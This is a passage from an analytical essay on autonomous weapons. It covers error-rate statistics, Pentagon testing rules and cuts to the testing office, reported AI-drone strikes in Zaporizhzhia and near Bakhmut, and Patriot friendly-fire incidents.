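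Armies would also lose targets. Wood mentions that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, wounded soldiers and assault troops. An object-only weapon would have to leave these vehicles alone, which would protect families fleeing in similar cars but also benefit soldiers who give up their armoured vehicles. As more soldiers travel this way, the pressure to add ordinary vans to the target profile grows.

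### Looking only for protected people and symbols

A more modest use of the technology would leave target selection to people and give the software only a veto. The software would check for signs that an attack should not go ahead, such as a red cross, a white flag or raised hands, and make the weapon break off if it found any. It would never have to classify anyone as a lawful target. If it missed a red cross, the strike would be no worse than one with an ordinary missile, so the veto could be useful even if it were far from perfect.

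The veto's weakness is that most protected people carry no sign. A family in a car has no emblem, nor does a shepherd, and an unconscious soldier can't raise his hands. Suppose that 100 strikes would hit protected people, and that in 10 of them the target displays a sign the software is designed to detect. If it detects nine of the ten, 91 wrong strikes remain. A commander who trusts the veto might also approve riskier attacks. If that led to 10% more wrong strikes before the veto, about 100 would remain after it.

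The absence of a protected sign is also no evidence that a target is lawful. If an army let its weapons attack anything without a red cross or a white flag, it would reverse the rule on doubt by making people prove to a machine that they were protected. The veto is therefore safest on a weapon whose target a person has already chosen. It can also help an object-only weapon avoid a marked ambulance, but it would not stop the weapon for the people in the bus queue unless its designers made it respond to any person. That broader rule would protect far more civilians, but it would also stop the weapon whenever crew members stood beside the tank.

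## How reliability could be measured and shown

A commander deciding whether to send an autonomous weapon near a town needs to know how often it attacks the wrong people. A claim of "95% reliability" is too vague to help, because it could refer to anything from recognising tanks to landing safely. A more useful claim might be that, with 95% confidence, the weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilians who come into its view in open farmland, by day, in summer, against a uniformed enemy who uses no decoys. If the season or the enemy changes, testers have to establish the figure again.

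The unit of an error rate matters as much as the rate itself. Suppose a detector wrongly labels a civilian as a target in one picture out of 1,000, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. A civilian who stays in view for a minute appears in 600 pictures. If errors in different pictures were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be 45%. Real errors tend to repeat from one picture to the next, so the true chance is lower, but a manufacturer could still accurately advertise a false alarm rate of 0.1% for a weapon that endangers far more than one civilian in 1,000.

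Recall and force termination need their own figures, such as the share of abort orders that take effect within four seconds while a jammer of a given power is 1 km away. Engineers can collect these fairly easily by sending the same order thousands of times. Mistakes in telling combatants from civilians are much harder to count.

### Twenty combatants among 1,000 people

Precision is low when targets are rare, whether they are people or the military vehicles in the earlier road example. Suppose a munition searches a valley where 1,000 people live, 20 of whom are combatants it may lawfully attack. Its detection rate is 95% and its false alarm rate is 5%. It labels 19 of the combatants as targets, but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so its precision is 19 out of 68, or 28%. Detecting all 20 combatants would raise its precision only to 29%. But if its designers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%,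 it would label 19 combatants and about one civilian as targets, and its precision would be about 95%.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *s* the share of combatants among the people in view:

*precision = (d × s) ÷ (d × s + f × (1 − s))*

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes the other two.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Precision with a 5% false alarm rate | Precision with a 0.1% false alarm rate |
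|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 28% | 95% |
| 1 | 2% | 49% |

The commander therefore also has to know what share of the people present are combatants, which changes as civilians flee or come home. Where only one person in 1,000 is a combatant, even the better weapon attacks about as many civilians as combatants.

Even with a precision of 95%, an army that flew 1,000 missions over valleys like the one above would attack about 980 civilians. The law sets no pass mark, so someone would have to decide whether that total was tolerable before setting one for a test.

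### Three thousand civilians without a mistake

Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes a large test. Suppose a weapon's true rate is exactly 0.1%. Its chance of getting past one civilian without a mistake is 0.999. If the encounters are independent, its chance of getting past *n* civilians is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 1,000 civilians it still has a 37% chance of a clean record, so a clean record at that point proves little. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5%:

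*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

Identifying about 3,000 civilians without an error is enough for 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is below 0.1%. (The number of civilians needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum error rate being tested for.) A weapon with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would still pass about one time in 20, so a company that submitted 20 such designs could expect one to pass.

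If the weapon makes one mistake, the test can continue, but the testers need about 4,700 encounters in total to reach the same conclusion, and about 6,300 if it makes two. They also have to set the rules beforehand, because people who keep testing until the results look good are more likely to approve an unreliable weapon.

A weapon only slightly better than required will probably fail the test. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 encounters without a mistake only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time. Detection takes far fewer trials to show, since finding 59 targets out of 59 is enough to demonstrate a detection rate above 95% with the same confidence. Testers will therefore usually have evidence that a weapon finds its targets long before they have evidence that it spares everyone else.

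Testing is expensive mostly because the trials must be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 pictures of one farmer in 100 seconds, but his coat, the light and the field behind him hardly change. If the software gets the first picture right, it will probably get the rest right too, so the 3,000 pictures of this encounter count as only one trial.

Filming 100 people in each of 30 villages would be better, but neighbours share weather, clothing and scenery. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per village and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a village are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a *ρ* of 0.1 gives a divisor of 10.9, so the 3,000 encounters count as only about 275 independent ones. A record with no false alarms would then show only that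 the false alarm rate is below about 1.1%, eleven times the intended limit.

Testers also have to cover the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Four kinds of terrain, four seasons, and day and night make 32 combinations, and testing each with 3,000 civilians would take 96,000 civilians in total. If testers instead spread 3,000 encounters over all 32, each combination gets about 94, and finding no errors in one combination shows only that the error rate there is below about 3%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations.

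Nobody can stage every situation a weapon might face, so testers use simulation. According to the guidebook, fast computers can examine a system's behaviour over trillions of simulated scenarios. This is a good way to find faults but much weaker as proof that there are none, because simulated civilians are only as varied as the programmers made them. If nobody thought to include a woman carrying firewood on her shoulder, a trillion runs will not reveal that the software mistakes the firewood for a rocket launcher.

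Another option is to run the software on an unarmed surveillance drone and record whom it would have attacked. This would test the software on real people in real places, but investigators would have to find out whether each person was a combatant or a civilian, which they could not do from the pictures alone. If they were wrong about one person in 100, they could not measure a software error rate of one in 1,000.

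### When a result goes out of date

An autonomous weapon may change after it passes its tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that training a model several times on the same data may produce different models. Compressing a model to fit another computer may also change how well it works. The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a weapon enters service, and it requires test organisations to detect when incoming data drifts away from the data the model was trained on.

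That is sensible, but full testing can take longer than the time between updates. If testers can stage 50 independent encounters a day, 3,000 take 60 days. A manufacturer that updates its software every month to keep up with new decoys would always be supplying a version that nobody had fully tested. Running the new version on stored pictures takes only hours and would catch an update that had made the software worse at familiar scenes. It would not catch problems with scenes that nobody had filmed yet, and a move to unfamiliar country can cause such problems, as the Air Force's experimental program showed.

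An enemy can make errors more common than the statistics above suggest, because those statistics assume that chance decides which scenes the weapon encounters. If one scene in 1,000 makes a weapon select the wrong target, an enemy who discovers that scene can reproduce it every day, and the weapon can then fail more often than it did in testing, even if the test was accurate.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

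American weapons go through developmental testing, which looks for faults while engineers can still fix them, and operational testing, which tries the weapon under realistic conditions. The manual applies to operational tests. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar scenes and share no examples with the other sets. That separation would have prevented the flaw in the mountain-search data, where most of the test pictures in one release were copies of training pictures.

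The manual requires test plans to include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" (recall here meaning the detection rate), but each programme sets its own required values. Accuracy would be a particularly poor choice for a weapon. In the valley with 20 combatants, software that labelled everybody a civilian would be 98% accurate despite detecting no combatants, while the munition with the 5% false alarm rate would be 95% accurate. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned its search tactics through reinforcement learning would therefore fall partly outside the manual.

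The 2025 guidebook for developmental testers says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "untestable, or poorly defined", and that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when no operator is in control. It also says that no single method can produce enough evidence, so testers should combine evidence from simulation, mathematical analysis of the software, live trials and other methods into one structured argument that the system is safe and effective.

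With trillions of combinations, an argument of this kind is probably the only realistic approach. Its strength depends on whether each method can catch failures the others miss. For example, if a simulation shows combatants in clean uniforms, a live trial with actors dressed the same way adds little. The American think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of a system "may not correlate directly to operational performance", so a programme could improve its scores without the system performing any better in the field.

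For weapons already in service, the manual calls for monitoring support, including automatic alerts, ways to disengage, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This could work well for a defensive gun that stays in use on the same ship for years. But a munition that makes a one-way flight out of contact sends back no monitoring data, and its owners may never learn whom it hit.

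#### ASIMOV

Through its ASIMOV programme, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to measure how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, which is harder than measuring error rates. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, DARPA asks researchers to break ethical values into parts and devise ways to score each one. Research teams are building software that generates many variations of a scenario with what DARPA calls "increasing ethical difficulties". A simple version might have a tank alone in a field, and later versions might add a farmhouse, then a family in it, then doubt about whether the family has left.

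According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems*, seven organisations are carrying out the research, and DARPA wants military testers to be able to use the results. A graded scale of this kind could show where a weapon's performance starts to collapse, which an average would hide. But a high score would apply only to the scenarios in the generator, and somebody still has to decide the right answer in each one. DARPA says it aims to build the foundation for a benchmark, which is still far from setting a pass mark.

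### Fewer testers

While these methods were being developed, the Pentagon cut the office that was supposed to enforce them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed or had never been properly tested. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions" and shrink to 30 civilian posts. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that these functions slowed deployment of the best systems.

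The size of the cut depends on which figure is used for the number of authorised civilian posts before it. A letter from members of Congress, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, puts the number at 126, while the breakdown in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, adds up to 89. By January 2026 the testing office had recovered to 45 posts. Its land warfare group recovered least, falling from 19 posts to 4 and then rising to 5.

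The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 to 173. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in areas they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings might now reach soldiers. This warning came from people whose workload had grown, and it does not show how many weapons are faulty. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The loss of outside help is easier to verify. The Pentagon ended all of a research institute's work for the office, as CBS News reported, and the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months.

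For autonomous weapons, the biggest gap in oversight may be in fast-track purchases. According to the letter, which cites GAO, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The office's staff worried that the armed services might use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. Cheap drones with software that changes every few months are well suited to fast-track purchase.

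Outsiders can also see less than before, because by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The reports were one of the few places where the public might see a weapon's failures alongside its maker's promises. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect them to cause costly mistakes, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

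The office that puts the Pentagon's AI principles into practice is also short of staff. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division managing training on the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and that GAO expected little improvement. GAO also surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, but some of the projects were at an early stage and may still be monitored.

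Hegseth argued in a speech in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He is partly right, because soldiers die while they wait for better equipment. But testing does not have to be slow. In December 2025, GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and it made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon to do the same. By August 2026, according to the letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them.

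### Better than a soldier?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that an autonomous weapon need not be perfect, only better than the human soldiers it would replace. Soldiers are sometimes frightened, exhausted or angry, and they may shoot early because waiting could get them killed. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until somebody shoots at it. It can also combine readings from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin presented better-than-human performance as a goal for research, not a description of existing weapons, and has supported a moratorium until machines can meet it.

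Human conduct is sometimes a low standard to measure autonomous weapons against. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A good video link doesn't guarantee that a person will decide correctly either. In August 2021, American forces used drones to follow a white car around Kabul for hours, mistook its driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

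But neither example provides an error rate. The survey measured cruelty rather than mistaken identity, so it supports Arkin's point about anger but doesn't show whether software would recognise civilians more often than soldiers do. The Kabul strike can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many civilians drone crews have watched and correctly left alone. The count of mistakes is also incomplete. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks before admitting the error, and most strikes get far less attention from journalists.

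A fair trial would show soldiers and software the same recorded scenes, with the same time to decide and the same rules about when to shoot, and score both against what investigators had established about each person. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for autonomous weapons. The trial would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly fired on 2% of civilians and the software on 1%, each would need to judge about 2,300 civilians for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, each would need to judge about 23,500.

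The design of the trial could also determine the winner. Software would probably tell combatants from civilians more accurately than a pilot who saw one blurred thermal picture for a fifth of a second, but less accurately than a soldier who could shout at the person and wait for an answer. Arkin's comparison leaves out a soldier who receives the software's warning and can overrule it. If the soldier and software together made fewer mistakes than either alone, replacing the soldier would not be the safest use of the software, even if the software made fewer mistakes than the soldier alone.

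A machine that did better than soldiers in the trial would not necessarily reduce the number of civilians killed. If its error rate were half theirs, but it was so cheap that the army made ten times as many attacks, there would be five times as many wrong strikes. The mistakes would also be more alike. One nervous soldier may mistake a shepherd's stick for a rifle, but after a bad software update, every munition in the fleet may do so until somebody notices.

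## What autonomous drone attacks in Ukraine show

There are two reasonably detailed accounts of autonomous weapons being used in Ukraine. One is about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The other is about a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, which reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Nobody has published a controlled trial of autonomous weapons against people.

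### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosive and flies 30 to 60 km, depending on the version, according to 24 Kanal. Its crew had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where onboard software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, as Kramer reported for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed a 19-year-old student, who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48.

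Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The computer's contents were not encrypted and included pictures of the terrain, which help a drone stay on course by following landmarks, and code that officials say showed what types of target the drone had been trained to attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Some of the Russian test drones exploded on impact, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.

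Most of these findings have other possible explanations.

| Finding | Explanation that does not involve software choosing a target |
|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | The drone was flying to fixed coordinates |
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone was steering by landmarks or using terminal guidance |
| Stored pictures of terrain | The drone was steering by landmarks, as Tomahawk cruise missiles could in the 1980s |
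| Code listing types of target | None that is obvious for a drone with no link to an operator |

The Jetson Orin computer is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it looks, because Russia also uses it for terminal guidance, according to an analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*. But terminal guidance requires a human to mark the target, and nobody could do that in flight without a radio link. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a list of target types. Together, the findings make a good case that software was meant to choose the target, but that case depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian officials' descriptions.

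Outsiders have confirmed much less. Reporters saw debris from two drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed from the photographs were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. Accounts differ on which computer the investigators read. Meduza took it to be the one from the fatal strike, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news-agency report, says the data came from drones that had not exploded. If the Norwegian report is right, investigators inferred how the fatal drone worked from similar ones, which would be reasonable but less certain than reading the drone's own code.

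Later articles mostly retell the original report, so they add little confirmation. When Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) returned to the strike in November, it relied on the same investigators. Warnings from before the strike are more helpful because they show that Ukraine didn't invent these drones afterwards to explain the deaths, though the warnings came from a Ukrainian official. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya drone without a control antenna. Two days later, according to 24 Kanal, he warned that drone detectors would no longer protect people.

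### A bad target, an untested choice and a crash

Humans decided to attack a gas station. A gas station is normally a civilian object, and none of the reports suggests that this one was supplying the army. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Better software would not have corrected the decision to attack a gas station, and a drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed more people.

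The software had to choose an object at the station. If its developers had trained it to look for propane tanks, choosing one would have been a success by their standards. Whether it recognised a tank before the crash is unknown. A drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said it was trained in virtual reality, which may have prepared it poorly for a real street. No published account mentions any attempt to detect and avoid people.

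The deaths came from a crash. A careless pilot or a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, though a pilot with working video might have seen the building or the people in time to turn away. The strike therefore helps show the danger of a weapon that nobody can contact. Many headlines presented it as a killing by AI, but it is poor evidence of how often software mistakes civilians for targets.

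The drone may not even count as an autonomous weapon under the definition discussed in Geneva, which on the chair's reading excludes weapons sent against a specific target that humans have chosen. Russia could argue that the target was the gas station and that the software only picked the point of impact. The reported code fits better with the target being a propane tank that the software selected, since the developers had apparently specified a type of object and left the drone to find one. But an army could still use the first interpretation to try to keep such drones outside a future treaty.

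### Could anyone have stopped it?

The crew could not recall the drone because it had no antenna to receive orders. At an illustrative speed of 30 m/s, a 30 km flight takes almost 17 minutes. If a bus had pulled in at the station during that time, the crew would not have known, and they could not have stopped the drone anyway.

Only the Ukrainians had any way to stop such a drone in flight. They first shot some down with interceptor drones in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Shooting them down is difficult because they give off no radio signals for a detector to pick up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Removing the antenna protected the drone from jamming, but it also meant that the people near the station depended on someone shooting it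 down.

Investigators have not reported finding a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a boundary. That doesn't prove there was none, because officials have described only parts of the code. The intact drones are slightly better evidence, because any self-destruct devices they carried had also failed. An unexploded Molniya can leave up to 5 kg of explosive in a street or on a roof.

A time limit or a geographic boundary would probably not have saved the three victims. The drone crashed close to the station, so it was presumably inside any limits its crew would have set. A warhead that stayed unarmed until the drone had a clear path to its target might have prevented the explosion at the wall. A rule to break off the attack near people might also have helped, if the software could have detected the student in time and the drone had somewhere safe to go.

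### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test took place around mid-2024 but became public only on 10 June 2026, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine that ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to an AI "Terminator mode", in which they searched a chosen area and attacked whatever they found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), inspection by piloted drones then showed that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

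Kokhanovskyy's word is the only evidence that this happened, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He sells drones and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), so he gains if people believe that such weapons work. Outsiders cannot check his account, but it is plausible because he was speaking at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, about something his government's current rules forbid, and the result he described was modest.

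#### Choosing an area instead of a target

The people who planned the test had in effect separated soldiers from civilians when they chose the area, so the quadcopters did not have to. If everyone inside is an enemy soldier who can still fight, software that recognises only "person" and "vehicle" will select lawful targets. The distinction then depends on what the planners know about the area and how long that knowledge stays accurate.

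The precision formula from the previous section shows how much rests on that knowledge. A weapon that attacks everyone it detects, and detects everyone equally well, has the same detection rate and false alarm rate. The two cancel out:

*precision = (d × s) ÷ (d × s + d × (1 − s)) = s*

The weapon's precision is the share of lawful targets among the people in the area. If 98 of 100 people there are lawful targets, its precision is 98%. In the valley described earlier, with 20 combatants among 1,000 people, its precision would be 2%. A sharper camera would help it find more people but would not change either figure.

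Suppose planners watch a ruined street for two days, see only enemy soldiers, and launch drones on the third. If a civilian had returned overnight, the drones would attack her as readily as any soldier, and nobody would be watching the video. They would also attack a Ukrainian patrol that had taken a wrong turn. InternetUA, retelling an Ars Technica report, mentions both dangers and notes that such a mission needs careful planning.

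A soldier trying to surrender would be no safer, although the law protects him. Standing in the open with his hands raised would only make him easier to detect. The same goes for a wounded man crawling out of a trench. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include people who are out of the fight.

A defender of the test could fairly compare it to artillery, which also kills people in a chosen area and gives them no chance to surrender. On a stretch of front that held only soldiers, ten small drones might do less damage to the surroundings than a barrage would. The test may have been lawful if the planners had good reason to think the area was free of civilians. But the comparison is a weaker answer to the ICRC's concern about swarms that cannot recognise surrender.

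#### Seven missing drones

Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones, so recall was impossible here as well. The published accounts don't mention a time limit or a self-destruct device, but a quadcopter's small battery would have ended the search fairly soon.

In his account, ten drones took off, and the inspection found about three things that they had hit. If each hit took one drone, about seven are unaccounted for. Several may have struck the same truck, and others may have missed, crashed or landed with live warheads. Three out of ten is not a hit rate either, because Kokhanovskyy has not said how many targets were in the area.

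The inspection also came too late to settle whether the strikes were lawful. A piloted drone can film a body, but the footage won't show whether the man had his hands up a minute earlier. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia did have some intact computers to read.

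One academic who commented on the test concluded it must have shown that keeping humans involved is militarily more effective. That could explain why the test was not repeated, but the rules could also be the reason, and nobody has published a comparison with piloted drones.

### Ukraine's rules and the trials in Crimea

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware describes the ban more narrowly, as a ban on autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, and reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax it.

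The difference matters because Ukraine has kept testing. On 30 July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as defence minister, described a drone that chooses targets by itself with no radio connection to a pilot. He said in an interview for Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. If the ban covers only attacks on people, trials against radars or fuel depots would not break it. If it covers all autonomous operation, either the trials had an exemption or the ministry broke its own rule.

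Fedorov's account is useful because he had run the ministry. But he also strongly supports such weapons, and he named an AI weapon being tested in Ukraine among the projects he might work on in private business. He did not say what the drones attacked, how many flew or what would make them stop. Meduza wrote that no deaths from the trials had been reported as of late August, but that is weak reassurance about strikes on territory that Russia controls.

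Requiring a human to verify the target may also protect people less than it seems to. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. An operator who approves whatever the screen suggests would satisfy the rule without adding much protection. But an operator with a link to the drone can still call off an attack, which nobody could do in Zaporizhzhia or near Bakhmut.

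### How common autonomous attacks are

These attacks are still exceptions. In June 2025 neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Meduza reported that by August 2026 both sides were using machine vision widely, but that terminal guidance was its only use at scale. Most of the "AI drones" in news reports from Ukraine therefore still attack targets that an operator has chosen, and are not autonomous weapons.

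Russia seems to have moved further towards autonomy this year. Ukraine dates Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russian forces attacked gas stations in Kharkiv the same month with another AI-equipped drone, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, and that observers saw V2Us select targets independently. But the analyst whom UNITED24 Media quoted on the Jetson Orin described the V2U's machine vision as terminal guidance, so specialists have classified the same drone differently. The scale of use is also uncertain. Beskrestnov spoke of mass use of autonomous Molniyas in July, while the units shooting them down said that Russia typically launched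 up to ten and was still testing them.

Some Ukrainian equipment is equally hard to classify. According to LB.ua, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March that their Bumblebee drones can pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. If "without a pilot" means only that the drone can finish an attack after the link fails, this is terminal guidance. If the drone can also choose the target, it is an autonomous weapon, and using it would seem to conflict with the ministry's rules.

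There is no good published hit rate for autonomous strikes on the ground. AI-assisted interceptor drones succeed up to 95% of the time, according to UNITED24 Media, but that is a best case against aircraft, with no bystanders to mistake for the target. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80% for strike drones, but as a forecast of what they might achieve. Even a measured hit rate would only show how often drones hit what they aim at, so a drone that struck the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would have counted as a hit.

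For now, AI in Ukrainian weapons mostly identifies equipment such as camouflaged tanks, and Fedorov's aides offered this as reassurance in Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026). But Ukraine has collected more than five million annotated battlefield videos and opened its data to companies in allied countries to train AI models. Some of the videos show how people react as a drone closes in, for example by running or hiding. This footage could help software find soldiers, but it would not be enough to tell them from civilians, who also run and hide from drones.

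## Whether any current system meets all three requirements

The case against current autonomous weapons begins with recall, which needs a communications link that war often breaks. Without the link, only the weapon's onboard rules can end an attack. The rules that would protect civilians best work only if the software can recognise what is in front of the weapon, and nobody has shown that current software does this reliably around civilians. If these claims hold, nobody can count on a weapon that has lost contact near civilians to meet all three requirements.

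| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| War often breaks the link | Partly measured. The physics of jamming is well established and many Ukrainian units have switched to cables, but there is no public rate of lost contact |
| Without a link, only on-board rules can end an attack | True by definition, unless somebody shoots the weapon down |
| The most protective rules depend on recognising the scene | Inferred. A timer can't respond to refugees who walk up beside a tank |
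| Nobody has shown that software does this reliably around civilians | Partly measured. Public tests found large drops in accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but the military ones did not test whether software can tell soldiers from civilians |

The argument shows only that nobody has publicly demonstrated a weapon that meets all three requirements. One may still exist, because an army may have better software and secret tests to prove it. That possibility hardly matters to a commander who can't see the tests, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the technology can't work. Failing the requirements also doesn't make a weapon unlawful because, as Wood objects, the law does not expect a bomb to tell soldiers from civilians.

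The argument is also about weapons used near civilians. The best counterexamples come from places like the open sea, where a weapon may not need to recognise people at all.

### Safeguards that fail together

A weapon with three imperfect safeguards could still be very safe if the safeguards failed at different times. Suppose software selects the wrong target in 200 of 10,000 attacks, or 2%. An independent check that catches 90% of those mistakes leaves 20 wrong strikes, or 0.2% of all attacks. A check that uses the same camera and model as the software, and so catches only 10% of the mistakes, leaves 180 wrong strikes, or 1.8%.

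Adding a sensor doesn't always make a check independent. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, the engineer Missy Cummings describes a self-driving Cruise car that drove into the back of a San Francisco bus in March 2023. The car had a laser scanner, which should have made such a crash nearly impossible at low speed, and its sensors detected the bus. But the bus was articulated, with a soft joint in the middle, and the software failed to identify it correctly and in effect filtered out its rear half.

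A human operator is a much more independent check, but only while the link works. ARI argues that autonomy is most useful to an army when communications fail, which is also when nobody can call the weapon back. Suppose an operator with a working link would stop 90% of the 200 wrong strikes, and the link is down in 20% of attacks.

If the software's mistakes are unrelated to link outages, 40 of them happen while the link is down and the operator misses 16 of the others, leaving 56 wrong strikes. If 80% of the mistakes happen while the link is down, 164 wrong strikes remain, even though the operator catches the same share of the mistakes made while the link is up.

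Mistakes could well cluster like this, because defenders tend to put jammers, decoys and smoke around the same positions, and some weapons let software choose targets only after contact fails. But jamming is often heaviest near the front, which many civilians have left, so mistakes there may hit wrecks and decoys more often than people. Nobody has published data that would show how strong the clustering is.

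### Defences against missiles

Ship and base defences are the strongest counterexamples. ARI lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among weapons that can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. Their crews usually sit close by, so an enemy can't easily jam the order to hold fire. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot, in its automatic mode, fires unless an operator halts it, and that the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Because the targets are missiles, the software doesn't have to decide who is a combatant.

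Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 is partly good and partly alarming. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the batteries, which had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

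Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Because enemy missiles were so rare, even this low false alarm rate meant that two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a precision of about 82%.

The system mistook the Tornado for a missile built to home in on radars. US Central Command blamed a failure in the transponder that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to ARI.

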